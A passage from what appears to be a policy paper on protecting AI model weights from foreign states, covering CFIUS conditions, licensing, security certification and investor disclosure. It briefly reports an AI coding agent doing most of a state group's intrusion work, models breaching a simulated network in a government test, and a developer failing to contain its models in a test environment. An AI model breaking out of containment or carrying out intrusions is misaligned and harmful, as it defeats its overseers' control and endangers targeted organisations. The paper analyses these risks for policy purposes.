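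CFIUS might try to restrict what OpenAI keeps at the campus by attaching conditions to a new investment. If an Emirati fund wanted an observer seat at OpenAI, CFIUS could ask the company to keep its newest weights out of G42's buildings. OpenAI could reply that the new shares did not give G42 its access, because the company had agreed to the campus in 2025. CFIUS would have a better argument if the fund's money came with a promise to move more models to the campus.

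### How well developers protect their weights

CFIUS reports that US intelligence agencies think foreign governments are "extremely likely" to use a range of methods to obtain critical US technologies. Countries with closer ties to the United States have also used cyber espionage for this purpose. Friendly relations with Washington are therefore a poor reason to assume that a state will not try to steal weights.

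Attackers are also getting cheaper and more capable tools. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's AI coding agent against about 30 organizations, including technology companies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but only a few intrusions succeeded. In a test that British and American government institutes published in July 2026, the strongest closed models broke all the way through a simulated corporate network in six or seven of ten attempts. The network was weakly defended, and a leading developer should be much harder to attack.

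OpenAI's failure to contain its models that same month is more direct evidence about a developer's own security. The company misjudged how isolated one test environment was, and a thief would also need a hidden way out of a protected network to remove weights. OpenAI may guard its stored weights far better than that environment, and none of these incidents involved the theft of a leading model's weights. The incidents still give little reason to be confident that developers could stop a determined state. A developer could let outside experts try to steal its weights, then publish which of RAND's five security levels it had reached.

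### Licensing, security standards and disclosure

A license requirement for transfers of weights would cover the campus in Abu Dhabi whether or not an Emirati fund owned shares in OpenAI. Before OpenAI sent a copy, officials could require it to hold the encryption keys and allow inspections. They would need to limit the rule to copies of the weights and exclude use over the internet. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June, customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, and a narrow rule would avoid most of that harm. The rule would also work only if officials wanted to enforce it, and BIS relaxed its chip rules for the UAE in one day without asking for public comments.

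Security standards would address the 5 percent risk in the earlier example, which exists without any foreign investor. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system that borrows from American aircraft certification. A regulator would verify a developer's security measures before the developer trained a model above a certain computing threshold, and further obligations would continue after release. Checking in advance matters because a thief can take weights as soon as training produces them. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a developer might use a model internally without permission, and that regulators would find it hard to write a complete list of requirements.

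Requiring developers to disclose investors' rights would do more to address investors' influence than security standards would. CFIUS could find covered investments that nobody had filed, and directors could ask why one shareholder received more rights than another. Disclosure would also cost far less than securing a data center against a foreign intelligence service. But a public list of rights could show other investors what to ask for, so developers might prefer to give regulators the full terms and publish a summary.
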